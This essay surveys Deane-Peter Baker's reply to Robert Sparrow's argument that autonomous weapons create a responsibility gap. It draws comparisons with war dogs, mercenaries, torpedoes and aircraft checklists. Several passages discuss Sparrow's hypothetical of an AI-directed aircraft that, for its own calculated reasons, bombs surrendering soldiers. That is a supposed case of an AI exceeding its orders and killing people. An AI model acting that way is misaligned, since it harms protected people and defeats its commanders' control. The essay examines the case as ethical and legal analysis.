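# Deane-Peter Baker's reply to the responsibility gap argument against autonomous weapons

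## The argument that no one is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Diplomatic texts call it a lethal autonomous weapon system, or LAWS. One of the main moral objections to these weapons is that if a machine picks its own targets and kills someone wrongly, there may be no one who can justly be held responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and some of them conclude that armed forces should not use such weapons. The military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker argues that people remain accountable for what the weapons do and that the problem does not justify a ban. The best-known version of the argument he answers is in the philosopher Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007).

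Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, made it clear that they want to surrender, and threaten nobody. Nothing has malfunctioned. The system had full knowledge of the situation and had reasons for the attack. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or that the bombing would frighten other enemy troops. (These "reasons" need not imply an inner life, since they may be what an observer would call the result of a calculation over battlefield factors.) A human pilot who did the same would immediately face a war crimes charge, but this aircraft has no pilot, and it is unclear whom to try.

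### Sparrow's argument

Set out in numbered steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Fighting a just war requires that someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths that occur in it.
2. The people who designed and programmed an autonomous weapon cannot justly bear responsibility for killings that the weapon itself chose, unless they were negligent.
3. The officer who ordered its use cannot justly bear it either.
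4. Nor can the machine.
5. There is no other plausible candidate.
6. So it is wrong to use such a weapon in war.

Sparrow means moral and legal responsibility, not merely having caused a death. The opening premise rests partly on an idea of respect. An army that kills people without anyone taking responsibility for the decision treats them like vermin, and the relatives of the dead never learn who was responsible or why they died. The premise also has practical support. The rules of just conduct in war, such as the rule against attacking civilians, govern what people do, so applying them requires an identifiable person who did it. Prosecuting war crimes becomes pointless without one.

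Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war and that sometimes nobody is to blame for them. His premise rules out a weapon only if its nature makes it *typically* impossible to identify anyone responsible for the casualties. This qualification is important to Baker's reply, because an occasional gap in responsibility would not be enough to condemn the weapon on Sparrow's own terms.

Programmers are the obvious people to blame when a weapon does something it was not supposed to do, and Sparrow would blame them if they were careless. But they may have warned the military that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets. Those who send it into battle anyway then take on the risk. A system that learns from its surroundings may also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after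 leaving their care.

Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they already do with long-range artillery. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells may land off target, and answers for the people they kill. Sparrow thinks this precedent fails for a truly autonomous weapon. He argues that if autonomy were only unpredictability, more autonomous weapons would be less trustworthy, yet people generally expect "smart" weapons to hit the right target more often. Autonomy must therefore also mean that the officer's orders influence what the machine does without determining it. The more autonomous the weapon is in this sense, the greater the risk of blaming officers for decisions they did not control, and at some point the blame becomes unfair.

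This step seems the least secure. Sparrow admits that the sense in which such a machine "could" attack the wrong target must remain "somewhat mysterious", and he offers no test for when it becomes unfair to hold the commander responsible. An endnote on weapons of mass destruction suggests that the difference may lie in what the user could expect. People readily blame whoever uses such a weapon for all the deaths it causes, because the user could expect civilians to die, but the user of an autonomous weapon may have had no such expectation. If so, the commander's responsibility depends heavily on how much of the weapon's behaviour they can foresee.

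The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Holding someone morally responsible means regarding them as an appropriate target of blame and punishment, and Sparrow holds that punishment must make its target suffer. An army could dock a robot's wages, confine it or destroy it, but this would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that moved people as human suffering does, so that they would owe it recompense if it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow doubts that machines will ever meet this standard. A machine that did would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a human would still put at risk someone whose death matters.

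Sparrow gives much less attention to the claim that the list of candidates is complete. He does not examine the people who tested or approved the weapon, or the possibility that several people are each responsible for part of what happened. In another endnote, he grants that others can share some responsibility for an autonomous agent's actions, but maintains that those actions still cannot be attributed to anyone else because the agent is their author.

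Sparrow says that the only possible solution seems to be for the commander to accept the risk of blame, but he rejects it. It supplies someone to punish, but it may punish officers for things they could not control. Using the weapon is therefore unfair either to the people it might kill or to the officer who has to answer for their deaths. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens are more hopeful in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*. They agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war, but propose "blank check" responsibility, under which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for what the machines do. An officer who volunteers for this burden has less reason to call it unfair than one who never agreed to it, but it is less clear that volunteering makes anyone *deserve* blame for a particular killing.

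Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers to show how something can escape its commander's control and still not be responsible for what it does. Children make their own decisions in battle, which the adults who order them to fight do not fully control. Yet children do not understand the full moral dimensions of what they do, so it is not appropriate to punish them. Even a reliable child is not fully under control. A child assassin might be a surer way to kill a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height, but the child might still do something else. Sparrow places children, and perhaps future machines, between mere tools, whose users are responsible for their effects, and full moral agents, who are responsible for their own actions. In practice people tend to treat everything in this region as either a tool or an agent, but child soldiers show that this is not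 always convincing.

The comparison with child soldiers is more persuasive in showing that the child is not responsible than in showing that the adult is not. Whoever arms children and sends them into battle seems to be the right person to blame for the civilians they kill. A defender of Sparrow can answer that the adult is guilty of sending them, which is a different wrong from the killings, but would need a further argument to show that the adult is not also guilty of the killings. Baker prefers comparisons with war dogs and mercenaries, which suggest that whoever sends them to fight is often guilty of both.

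### Which machines the argument covers

Sparrow's argument concerns future weapons whose actions depend on internal states that work like beliefs and desires, and that revise those states as they learn. It does not cover most of the weapons that existed when he wrote. Cruise missiles, torpedoes and other "fire and forget" weapons find their way to a target or pursue it within narrow limits, and in Sparrow's view they raise no ethical questions beyond those that other long-range weapons raise.

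The boundary is unclear. Sparrow writes that autonomous weapons differ from existing ones in their capacity to choose their own targets, but his list of existing weapons includes the SLAM-ER, a cruise missile that could already choose a target once it reached its area of operations. That missile fits the ordinary definition of an autonomous weapon. By Sparrow's reasoning, though, it is closer to a shell that may land off target, and the officer who launches it remains responsible. Much of the later disagreement arises because people use the word "autonomous" for both kinds of machine.

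Requiring a human to approve every decision to fire would avoid the problem in the short to medium term, but Sparrow expects military competition to erode the requirement. Air combat is becoming too fast for human decisions, and an enemy can jam or destroy the communication links that supervision depends on. Even a pilot who gives the final order may be relying on a computer's judgement about which aircraft are hostile, and if that judgement is wrong, it is again unclear who is responsible.

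Nine years later, Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* (2016) adopted a less demanding definition of autonomy. This definition counts a weapon as autonomous if it can identify and choose targets without human oversight, and is complex enough that some uncertainty remains about what it will attack and why, even when it works perfectly. Sparrow concedes that the responsibility argument has been controversial and suspects that it needs a richer notion of autonomy than this one. At least some of the weapons then in early development seemed likely to have no agency, and it was arguably right to see them as carrying out the intentions of the people who commanded their use.

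Sparrow still supports a treaty banning autonomous weapons, but now on the grounds that using them to kill people expresses a profound disrespect for those people's humanity. Sparrow admits that this case relies partly on social convention, which makes it weaker than critics of the weapons might prefer. Sparrow never withdrew the 2007 argument, but by 2016 had stopped basing the case for a ban on it and thought that it applied, if at all, to the more sophisticated machines. Baker's book came out six years after that concession.

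### The term and the law

Andreas Matthias (2004) named the problem before Sparrow's paper, in *The responsibility gap*, which is about learning machines in general. His examples are civilian. A Mars rover that has taught itself to judge terrain drives into a hole. A lift that adapts to the traffic in its building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. A robot pet learns to save its battery by galloping and injures a child. On his account, people are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and control what happens. An ordinary machine's operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator because it specifies what the machine will do. When a machine changes its own rules during use, neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict its behaviour well enough to control it.

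Matthias did not conclude from this that learning machines should be prohibited, and he thought it unrealistic to expect society to give them up. Society already deals with accidents that are nobody's fault, usually by blaming no one and sharing the loss. The gap alone therefore does not show that anyone should stop using the machines, so Sparrow's argument also needs its premise about just war.

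The dispute also depends on the distinction between moral responsibility and accountability, which people often blur in ordinary speech. *Moral responsibility* means deserving blame or praise for an outcome, which philosophers usually think requires some control and knowledge. *Accountability* means having to answer for an outcome and bear its consequences, whether or not one deserves blame. A minister who resigns over an official's mistake is accountable for it but may be morally blameless. Similarly, the law sometimes imposes *strict liability*, which is liability for a harm without proof of fault.

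Military people often use *command responsibility* loosely for a commander's duty to answer for whatever the command does. The legal meaning is narrower. According to *Mind the Gap* (2015), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, it requires a superior-subordinate relationship in which the superior has effective control, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish the subordinate's crimes. The superior must also have known or had reason to know of the crime, and have failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it.

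Human Rights Watch argues that an autonomous weapon fits these elements badly. A machine cannot form criminal intent, so it commits no crime for which its commander could be liable. The commander may have no warning of an unlawful attack and no time to stop it, and cannot punish the machine afterwards. Even if the weapon is regarded as a tool instead of a subordinate, an operator who did not foresee the attack lacks the intent that a war crime requires. The report accepts that an officer who launched the weapon to kill civilians would be guilty, and that assigning responsibility to the state would be relatively easy.

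Neither concession satisfies Human Rights Watch. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, obliges states to prosecute war crimes, and the organisation wants individuals punished to deter crimes and give victims retribution. Strict liability would only compensate victims. Human Rights Watch therefore asks states to prevent the gap by banning fully autonomous weapons. Its legal argument is separate from Sparrow's moral one, but both rely heavily on the assumption that the people who make and use the weapon could neither foresee nor prevent the killing.

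Governments still raise the problem, including Austria, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Guatemala at the United Nations in May 2025 (Human Rights Watch, 2025). Others still reject the idea. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) attributes any accountability gap to deliberate or negligent choices by institutions rather than to the technology itself.

### Baker and the texts that contain the reply

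Baker is a professor of ethics at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) Canberra and works closely with the Australian armed forces on ethics training. From 2017 to 2019, Baker sat on the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, a network of researchers that advised national delegations in the UN debate. Baker developed the reply to the responsibility gap argument over several texts. *Autonomous Weapons and the Epistemology of Targeting* (Baker, 2018) compared autonomous weapons with homing torpedoes and other weapons already in service. *Introducing Guiding Principles for the Development and Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Baker, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) presented six principles from a group of ethicists, lawyers, technologists and military practitioners that had met in Canberra. One of the principles is that humans are responsible for the weapons' use.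 In *The Robot Dogs of War* (2021), Baker proposed mercenaries and military working dogs as better comparisons than the robots of science fiction. The main statement of the reply is the third chapter, "Control and Accountability", of *Should We Ban Killer Robots?* (2022), a short book that UNSW quotes Baker as calling an "attempt to pull together my views on this topic".

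## War dogs and mercenaries: who answers for a fighter one does not fully control

People in this debate often first compare autonomous weapons to the Terminator or to HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Baker thinks both comparisons are misleading. They suggest a machine with human intelligence that turns on its masters, whereas many autonomous weapons will probably run on "relatively pedestrian algorithms". A machine as intelligent as a person would also raise the separate question of whether it could itself answer for what it did, while the responsibility gap concerns machines that cannot. Baker wrote in 2022 that human-level machines were a long way off. That is harder to say now, but the two questions remain separate.

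Baker looks at fighters that armies already use without fully controlling them: military working dogs and mercenaries. Armies have used animals as weapons since at least the seventh century BC, when the cavalry of Magnesia, a Greek city in Asia Minor, released dogs to break up the enemy's ranks before charging. During the Second World War, an American project planned to drop bats carrying small firebombs over Japanese cities, where they would roost in attics and set the houses alight. An accidental release started a fire at a US base that burned a hangar and a general's car, but no one would hold the bats responsible.

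The closest modern parallel is the combat assault dog. Special forces send it into buildings ahead of them, wearing a camera and trained to attack any armed person it finds. Baker retells an unconfirmed newspaper report about a British patrol that came under fire in northern Syria in 2018. The handler took off the dog's muzzle and directed it into the house the shots were coming from. When the soldiers followed, they found the dog standing over a gunman whose throat it had torn out. The handler had decided where and when to send the dog, but not whom it would attack.

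In the 2021 chapter, Baker concludes from such comparisons that some common objections to autonomous weapons are "overstated, misguided, or otherwise dependent on outside circumstance". In the 2022 book, Baker reports knowing of no published ethical objection to using dogs as weapons, apart from concern for the dogs. This is some evidence that it is not always wrong to send a fighter that picks its own victims and cannot fairly be blamed, since otherwise someone would probably have objected to dogs on those grounds. But Baker also writes that these dogs usually help soldiers kill rather than killing anyone themselves, so the lack of objections may only show that the problem has seldom come up.

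### When the dog attacks the wrong person

The hard case is a well-trained dog that enters a building and attacks an unarmed civilian. *What is meant by "an accountability gap"?*, a training card that King's College London produced with Dstl, the British defence ministry's science laboratory, summarises how Baker handles such cases. According to the card, if a dog "goes rogue" and causes undue harm, there is never any doubt that its owner or handler answers for it, whether it is a neighbour's pet, a police dog or a combat assault dog. The trainer, or even the breeder, may also face questions about whether they contributed. The authorities may destroy the dog to protect the public, but the card quotes a line, evidently from Baker, that there is "no sense in which this is a punishment for the dog".

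Sparrow argues that machines cannot be punished because they cannot suffer. A dog can suffer, but people don't generally think that killing it does justice to the person it bit. Punishment must therefore require more than the capacity to suffer, presumably some understanding of why the act was wrong. A dog also has a mind of sorts, yet its handler is still responsible for what it does.

American military law works the same way. Warren and Hillas point out in *When Robots Go To War* that military dogs still count as equipment, despite an attempt in Congress to reclassify them as "Canine Members of the Armed Forces". A court-martial can try a dog's handler but not the dog. They cite Sergeant Michael Smith, a military police officer at the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. A court-martial convicted him on six counts for acts that included making a dog bite a detainee. Smith directed the dog, however,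 so responsibility is no harder to assign than when a soldier shoots a prisoner.

ACLU California Action's *Strong Statewide Laws are Urgently Needed in California* (2024), which campaigns for limits on police dogs, describes an incident in Benicia that comes closer to what Baker needs. Officers looking for a gunman had detained Gary Gregory, who was out walking a dog. He was kneeling with both hands behind his head when a police dog leapt from a car and bit him in the neck, rupturing his jugular vein. Nobody ordered the attack, but it is easy to say who made the mistake, because the handler had accidentally left the car door open. This helps Baker only a little, since Sparrow also blames people who are careless. Testing Baker's reply properly requires a case in which the handler, the trainer and the breeder all did their jobs properly.

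When the analogy is applied to weapons, the operator or commander corresponds to the handler. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph on gaps in US Department of War policy, similarly proposes holding operators accountable for the missions they authorise. The trainer corresponds to the people who train and test the system, and the breeder to the manufacturer, but these comparisons are looser. A breeder influences a dog's temperament, whereas a manufacturer's engineers may write the software that determines what counts as a target, so manufacturers would have much more to answer for than breeders do. One trainer may also both train a dog and vouch for it, while a weapons programme can split those jobs among several teams.

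### The analogy in British training

The card extends the analogy with examples that appear to be its makers' own. Someone agrees to look after a new neighbour's dog and gets a note about its meals and favourite toy. If the dog does something bad, the sitter is accountable, despite knowing little about it. The neighbour shares the accountability if the note left out something important, such as the dog's aversion to postmen. For military users, the example raises the questions of how much operators must know before they use a system and whether a manual is enough to teach them. The card also compares limits on a system's freedom to a walled exercise area, or to a leash that the handler can lengthen and then shorten if the situation changes.

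The dog-sitter is a harder case than the handler, because the sitter has neither trained the dog nor learned its habits. The neighbour's note falls far short of the operating manual that, according to Matthias, transfers control to the user, yet the sitter is still held accountable.

The card is good evidence that the analogy has reached the people who develop AI for the Ministry of Defence, but weaker evidence that the analogy is sound. Its stated purpose is to start discussions, and Baker was a visiting fellow at the Centre for Military Ethics of the university behind it in 2018, according to the author's note to The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018). The card's discussion questions also include whether teams have contingency plans for cases where accountability is unclear, such as system failures and "emergent behaviours", which fits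 poorly with the claim that accountability is never in doubt.

### What mercenaries add

Baker had written about mercenaries for years before comparing them with weapons. The 2022 book introduces them through complaints about their motives and loyalty that go back to Machiavelli, but the earlier work is clearer about accountability. In his master's thesis from about 2007, *Private Military Companies and Civil-Military Relations Theory*, Baker considers whether a government loses control when it hires a company to fight. The thesis does not discuss autonomous weapons. It relies on the political scientist Peter Feaver, who models civilian leaders and their armed forces as employer and employee. The employer cannot see everything the employee does, and the employee may want something different, but the employer can monitor and punish. The employer can therefore delegate a task without giving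 up responsibility for it.

Governments can treat a private company in much the same way. They can write limits into its contract, audit it and take tasks back. They can also withhold payment, cancel the contract or prosecute. One of Baker's examples is a shooting in Baghdad in September 2007, in which guards from the company Blackwater allegedly killed 13 civilians. Afterwards, the US secretary of state ordered cameras in the company's vehicles, recordings of its radio traffic and federal agents to accompany its convoys.

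Much of this monitoring would work for a weapon too. Armed forces can restrict where it operates, record what it does and withdraw it from service. The large difference is that they cannot punish it. A mercenary understands orders, can refuse an unlawful one and may deserve prison for a massacre, so the employer shares the blame with someone who can bear it. With a dog or a machine, any blame has to fall on people who did not choose the victim.

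Baker has sometimes downplayed mercenaries' ability to choose. In an essay against a UN resolution on mercenaries, Baker (2011) compares them to boxcutters, which can do good or harm depending on who uses them and for what purpose. A reader commented beneath the essay that mercenaries, unlike mindless tools, have a real choice about obeying orders. The reader has a point, but it does little to weaken the comparison when applied to weapons, because a machine is more like a boxcutter than a mercenary is.

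Mercenaries also show that accountability can be possible in principle but missing in practice. Soldiers went on trial for abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib, while private contractors involved in the abuse escaped prosecution. *PMFs and Accountability Gaps* (2010) describes a US statute that covered contractors employed by the Department of Defense, although other parts of the government also hired contractors. Baker's thesis treats such gaps as "simply a shortcoming of existing legislation", and Baker could say the same about autonomous weapons. That is a fair answer to the claim that accountability is impossible, but it offers less comfort to people harmed before legislators close the gap.

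### Accountable without being to blame

Sparrow could accept all of this about dogs and still object, because people sometimes answer for their dogs without deserving blame. Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Dogs* lists a 2011 Pennsylvania case in which a dog escaped from its owner's property and attacked another dog. An appeal court upheld the owner's conviction for failing to confine the dog, and ruled that the offence did not require a guilty mind. This is strict liability, so on that reading of the statute even an owner who took every care could be guilty. Strict liability may apply more readily to dogs trained to be dangerous. *Damned If You Do, Damned If You Don't*, a commentary by the law firm Naman Howell, describes a case about a police dog that had bitten three officers, in which a Texas appeal court found that a dog trained to bite has abnormally dangerous tendencies.

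If handlers answer for their dogs on this basis, the analogy gives Baker accountability but not the *just* responsibility that Sparrow asks for. A strict rule is tolerable when the offence is failing to keep a dog in, but it is hard to see how it could justify imprisoning a careful officer for a massacre. *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* defines accountability more broadly, as having to answer to others in one's community, and allows it to extend beyond one's own acts and omissions. Its example is managers who are liable for accidents at work. But they are liable if they did not reasonably ensure compliance with safety rules, so their liability still depends on fault.

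Baker could reply that a just war requires only accountability. Sparrow's concern for the relatives of the dead supports this, since an officer who has to explain the decision can give them answers, whether or not the officer deserves punishment. The objection that this is unfair to the officer would remain, although milder penalties would weaken it. A more ambitious reply is that handlers usually deserve some blame because they knowingly took a risk. Whether people who launch autonomous weapons also deserve blame depends on what they could foresee.

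### How far the likeness goes

Dogs are as independent in battle as the child soldiers Sparrow prefers as a comparison, and they are no more suitable for punishment. Yet few people would say there is a responsibility gap when a dog bites the wrong person, so a fighter's independence alone does not excuse whoever sent it.

A defender of Sparrow might answer that a dog merely reacts, while a child acts for reasons, as does an aircraft that bombs prisoners to frighten other troops. The difference is real, but it is less clear why the sender should be less responsible because the killer had reasons, when the killer cannot bear any responsibility itself. Champagne and Tonkens make the related point that accepting responsibility for what a child does is part of being a parent. The dog seems the closer comparison for the simple weapons that Baker mainly has in mind, but the child is closer for a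 machine that sets aside its instructions for its own reasons. Baker contrasts pedestrian algorithms with human-level intelligence and passes over the machines in between, which are the ones Sparrow wrote about.

The comparison with war dogs is weakest where it depends on how well handlers know their dogs. Warren and Hillas base a handler's personal responsibility on the training, trust and control that handler and dog build up together. An operator of autonomous weapons may have to oversee several machines at once. Warren and Hillas cite a research project that envisions at least six per person, and they warn that the operator might have only seconds to approve an attack, or little chance of communicating with the machines at all. Unlike a flaw in one dog, a flaw in a weapon's software is present in every copy, so a single error can affect many weapons.

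Machine learning can also make it harder to prove who is responsible. Responsible Statecraft reports that Laurie Blank of Emory University calls this problem "temporal accountability collapse". American strikes in Pakistan and Yemen sometimes targeted men because they were of military age and lived in a particular town. A system that learned from those campaigns could repeat the error years later, when it would be hard to trace the death to the original human mistake. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) goes further and concludes that no single actor can definitively be responsible, because the machine, its developers and its operators divide the decision between them. But responsibility can be divided without disappearing, as when a dog's handler and trainer each bear part of it for a bite. Blank's point is more damaging to Baker, because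 responsible people cannot be held to account if nobody can identify them.

Identifying the operator should be easier. In the article for The Strategy Bridge, Baker expected armed forces to prefer weapons they can switch between remote control and autonomous operation. Outsiders often could not tell which mode a weapon was in, but the person who switched it to autonomous operation would know. That person corresponds to the handler who takes off the dog's muzzle. The victim's family, though, would depend on the armed force to name that person.

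### Accepting the blame in advance

If handlers sometimes answer for things that are not their fault, their consent might make this fair, which is the idea behind the "blank check" that Champagne and Tonkens propose. Before any machines go into action, a president or general learns that the machines make their own decisions and that punishing them would be meaningless. Whoever authorises their use knowing this accepts the blame, and any praise, for whatever they do. The signatory needs no causal link to a particular killing beyond this agreement. Champagne and Tonkens compare the signatory to a ship's captain, who takes the blame for subordinate officers as part of the job. The consent must be informed and free, and responsibility arguably passes to anyone who forces the signatory to agree.

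Champagne and Tonkens do not endorse the weapons, and they think their proposal would discourage reckless use. Leaders who expect punishment for a massacre have good reason to make sure the machines behave properly, and no one should deploy them unless someone signs to accept responsibility. A cynic might object that a new signatory would replace each disgraced one, but Champagne and Tonkens reply that people learn from visible disasters.

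It is doubtful that consent alone can make someone responsible in the way Champagne and Tonkens claim. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan must pay if the friend defaults, and cannot complain of unfairness, but is not the one who defaulted. A general who signs the blank check is in a similar position. Champagne and Tonkens reply that a person can be to blame for an act without having caused it. But they also insist that only those who deserve punishment should receive it, which again raises the doubt about whether volunteering is enough to deserve it.

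The consent may also be less free than it looks. If officers must sign to hold high office, an ambitious one has a strong motive to sign and perhaps little idea of what the machines will do. A signature can also mean less the higher the signatory's rank. A president who signs once to cover every machine in a war has made no judgement about any particular mission, whereas the handler in Syria had at least heard the shots, knew the dog and decided to send it into that house.

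## Torpedoes and autonomous aircraft: the commander and the chain of deployment

Like the dog handler in Syria, someone who launches an autonomous weapon does not choose exactly whom it will attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) thinks this can weaken the user's moral responsibility. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) explains that the user of a remote-controlled weapon picks a specific target, while the user of an autonomous weapon specifies only a type of target, a search area and a period of time. The second user does not know which armoured vehicle the weapon will attack, where, or exactly when. The ICRC concluded that "it can be argued" that this user is not applying their intent to each attack. The ICRC (2022) still describes autonomous weapons as striking on the basis of a generalised "target profile".

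Baker answered in the 2018 article on the epistemology of targeting. The ICRC's description fits the Harop, an Israeli loitering munition, which circles over an area until it finds something to attack. In its autonomous mode, the Harop searches for radio emissions from air defence systems, then homes in on the source and explodes. Its operator has not picked out a particular radar. Baker responds "so what?", because armed forces have used weapons this way for decades.

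One of Baker's examples is the Mk 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s. A helicopter crew that picks up a brief sonar contact can launch the torpedo, which then finds a submarine with its own sonar. The operator intends the torpedo to hit any enemy submarine within range while it is still running, so hitting a different submarine from the one the crew detected still fulfils that intention. Baker writes that no one has ever suggested that the users of this torpedo fail to apply their intent to its attacks.

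Artillery crews also attack targets they have not individually chosen. In counter-battery fire, a radar tracks incoming shells to locate the enemy guns, and the crew fires at that location. They do not know exactly which soldiers and vehicles are near the guns, but they intend to hit all of them. Baker adds that a well-designed autonomous weapon could carry out its user's intent more precisely than counter-battery fire does, because the user can specify what to attack as well as where.

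These examples show that people can intend to destroy whatever fits a description. They show less about blame, because in each of them the weapon hits something its user wanted to hit, and Sparrow's problem arises when it hits something else. If a torpedo sank a friendly submarine, the crew's blame would depend largely on what they knew about other vessels nearby. Baker also thinks that the real issue is knowledge, and that the ICRC's concern is about how much people must know before they kill in war. Baker calls this concern legitimate, but argues that users of autonomous weapons should not be required to know more than users of weapons that are already accepted.

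But opinions about which weapons are acceptable can change. Armies used anti-personnel mines for decades before many states agreed to ban them in 1997. The ICRC compares autonomous weapons with landmines, whose users know where they put them but not who will set them off, or when. The torpedo resembles a mine in this respect, but it is much less likely to kill a civilian because there are few civilians underwater.

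The torpedo comparison is also a poor answer to the ICRC's point that a soldier can decide not to shoot someone who fits the description of a target, whereas a machine attacks whenever the description matches. A torpedo cannot make that decision either, but a submarine is unlikely to stop being a legitimate target in the few minutes before it is hit. An enemy soldier can surrender in a moment, as the soldiers in Sparrow's example do. Baker's comparisons therefore work best for weapons that attack radars, ships and vehicles in places with few civilians.

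### How much control a weapon needs

Baker's idea of a *morally appropriate degree of control* (MADOC) helps explain why a weapon may be acceptable in one place and not in another. The degree of control required rises with the risk of unjustified harm and also depends on the context. Diplomats and campaigners usually ask for "meaningful human control", but Baker finds this unhelpful because it is unclear how "meaningless" control would be control at all.

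Baker illustrates this with rifles. Many police officers now carry essentially the same rifles as soldiers, firing the same bullets, except that the police versions usually cannot fire automatically. Automatic fire gives the shooter less control over where each bullet goes, which is sometimes acceptable in combat but almost never acceptable for a local police officer.

Baker uses the same idea against Human Rights Watch, which argued in 2016 that identifying a legitimate target often depends on subtle cues such as tone of voice and body language. A soldier at a checkpoint may be able to pick up such cues, but a sniper cannot hear the target's voice, and a pilot who drops a 500-pound bomb on a command post can neither hear nor see the people inside. Applying the checkpoint standard everywhere would rule out almost every weapon used from a distance. Baker suspects that years of news coverage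 of counterinsurgency wars have led commentators to treat the rules for those wars as the rules for all wars.

This is a good reply to Human Rights Watch, but MADOC only ranks situations by how much control they need. It doesn't define how much is enough, so two officers could both accept it and disagree about whether to launch a Harop near a town. It also only partly resolves the question of blame. An officer who launches a weapon with too little control has done something wrong even if nobody is hurt, but if the officer had enough control and the weapon killed a civilian anyway, MADOC doesn't settle who, if anyone, is to blame.

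According to the King's Centre for Military Ethics' *Principles into Practice*, Baker treats knowledge as the key to understanding meaningful control in his 2022 book. The centre gives the example of a device with an unlabelled off switch, which only someone who knows about the switch can control. A commander may therefore lack control of a weapon that a better-trained commander could control.

### The Canberra principles and the aircraft checklist

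The 2018 article has little on how an armed force should divide responsibility among its members. Baker took up this question as one of the four steering group members of the Canberra Working Group, which met in Canberra in April 2019. The group's *Guiding Principles for the Development and Use of LAWS* took no position on whether developing or using the weapons is acceptable. It followed the example of the Montreux Document, which sets out good practice for states that hire private military companies but does not endorse their use.

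Under the group's principle that humans are responsible for the weapons' use, operators bear the main duty to obey international humanitarian law, and they fulfil it through the chain of command. Humans answer for the effects they intend and for unintended effects they could reasonably have foreseen. Under what the group calls "command and control accountability", armed forces should fit the weapons into their existing systems of command. The greater the risk to civilians, the more senior the person who authorises an attack should be, and the closer to the attack the authorisation should come. The group also wanted limits on how long a weapon operates on its own.

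An appendix shows how this might work for an aircraft. It compares the pre-flight checks for an ordinary bomber, a remotely piloted aircraft and a future autonomous one. All three need the same nine technical checks, including engine, fuel, sensors and software updates. They also need the same mission information, including the weapons on board, the weather, the latest intelligence and the aircraft's task. For the first two, an Authorising Officer then signs the aircraft out to its captain, who walks to the aircraft or to the ground control station.

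The autonomous aircraft has no captain. Someone programs it with the limits of the operation, including the *engagement criteria*, which determine what it may attack. Someone also confirms that the backup systems work. The Authorising Officer then signs the aircraft out and is responsible for ensuring that all checks and procedures have been carried out.

The group presents this as a small change to a familiar procedure, but admits that nobody yet knows exactly what checks an autonomous aircraft will need. The procedure does look familiar, but a pilot who receives an aircraft can also notice that the intelligence was wrong and turn back. In the autonomous version, much of that judgement has to go into the engagement criteria before take-off, and the group does not say in the appendix who writes them. The group also makes the officer responsible for ensuring that the steps were completed,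 which is different from being responsible for whether the criteria were sensible.

### A worked example: the civilian convoy

In a hypothetical case, an air force sends an autonomous aircraft to destroy enemy supply lorries on a road at night. The aircraft attacks a convoy of lorries carrying civilians fleeing the fighting and kills forty of them. Investigators consider three possible causes.

(a) *The engagement criteria were badly set.* A mission planner told the aircraft to attack any group of five or more lorries on the road after dark. That day's intelligence update had warned that civilians were leaving at night in lorries. The planner did not intend the civilians' deaths but could have foreseen them, and so is responsible for them under the Canberra principles. The Authorising Officer shares responsibility if they saw both the update and the criteria, or should have. So does a more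 senior commander who demanded such broad criteria.

(b) *Someone skipped a check.* A technician did not install a software update that would have marked the road as an evacuation route. The technician must answer for that, and the Authorising Officer must answer for signing the aircraft out without making sure the update was in place. If the technician falsified the record, the officer must still explain the decision but deserves much less blame, or none. The investigators would also have to establish that the update would have prevented the attack.

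(c) *The manufacturer concealed a defect.* Its engineers knew from tests that the aircraft sometimes mistook civilian lorries for military ones, and its managers hid the results to keep the contract. The planner and the officer did everything properly. The managers are to blame for the deaths, because they could foresee them and the officer could not. The government may also have to answer for not doing its own tests of the aircraft.

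The example supports Baker's view that an investigator still has people to question when there is no pilot. But someone behaved badly in each version, so none is the kind of case Sparrow has in mind. The example does not settle who, if anyone, is responsible for deaths that nobody could have foreseen.

The wrong person may also take the blame. Bo's *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* discusses research on aviation accidents which found that investigators kept blaming pilots even as automated systems took over more of the flying. The Authorising Officer in version (c) could be blamed in the same way, because the officer signed the form and the evidence against the manufacturer may be hard to find in its test records.

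### Whether the law can hold the commander liable

The legal doctrine of command responsibility does not cover these cases, though the phrase "command and control accountability" may suggest that it does. The doctrine concerns the crimes of subordinates, and a weapon is not a subordinate. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, considers the reply that commanders can direct, restrict or withdraw an autonomous weapon much as they would a soldier. But commanders can do this with any weapon, and nobody considers a missile a subordinate.

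Some lawyers argue that a commander can be liable if a machine carries out the physical part of a crime, such as attacking civilians, even though the machine cannot have a guilty mind. They point out that a commander can sometimes be liable when a soldier has an excuse, such as diminished mental capacity. Spadaro replies that such excuses are exceptional, while a machine can never have a guilty mind. Treating the machine's human operator as the one who committed the crime does not always solve the problem, because if the operator did not know enough to be guilty, the operator's superior has no crime to answer for.

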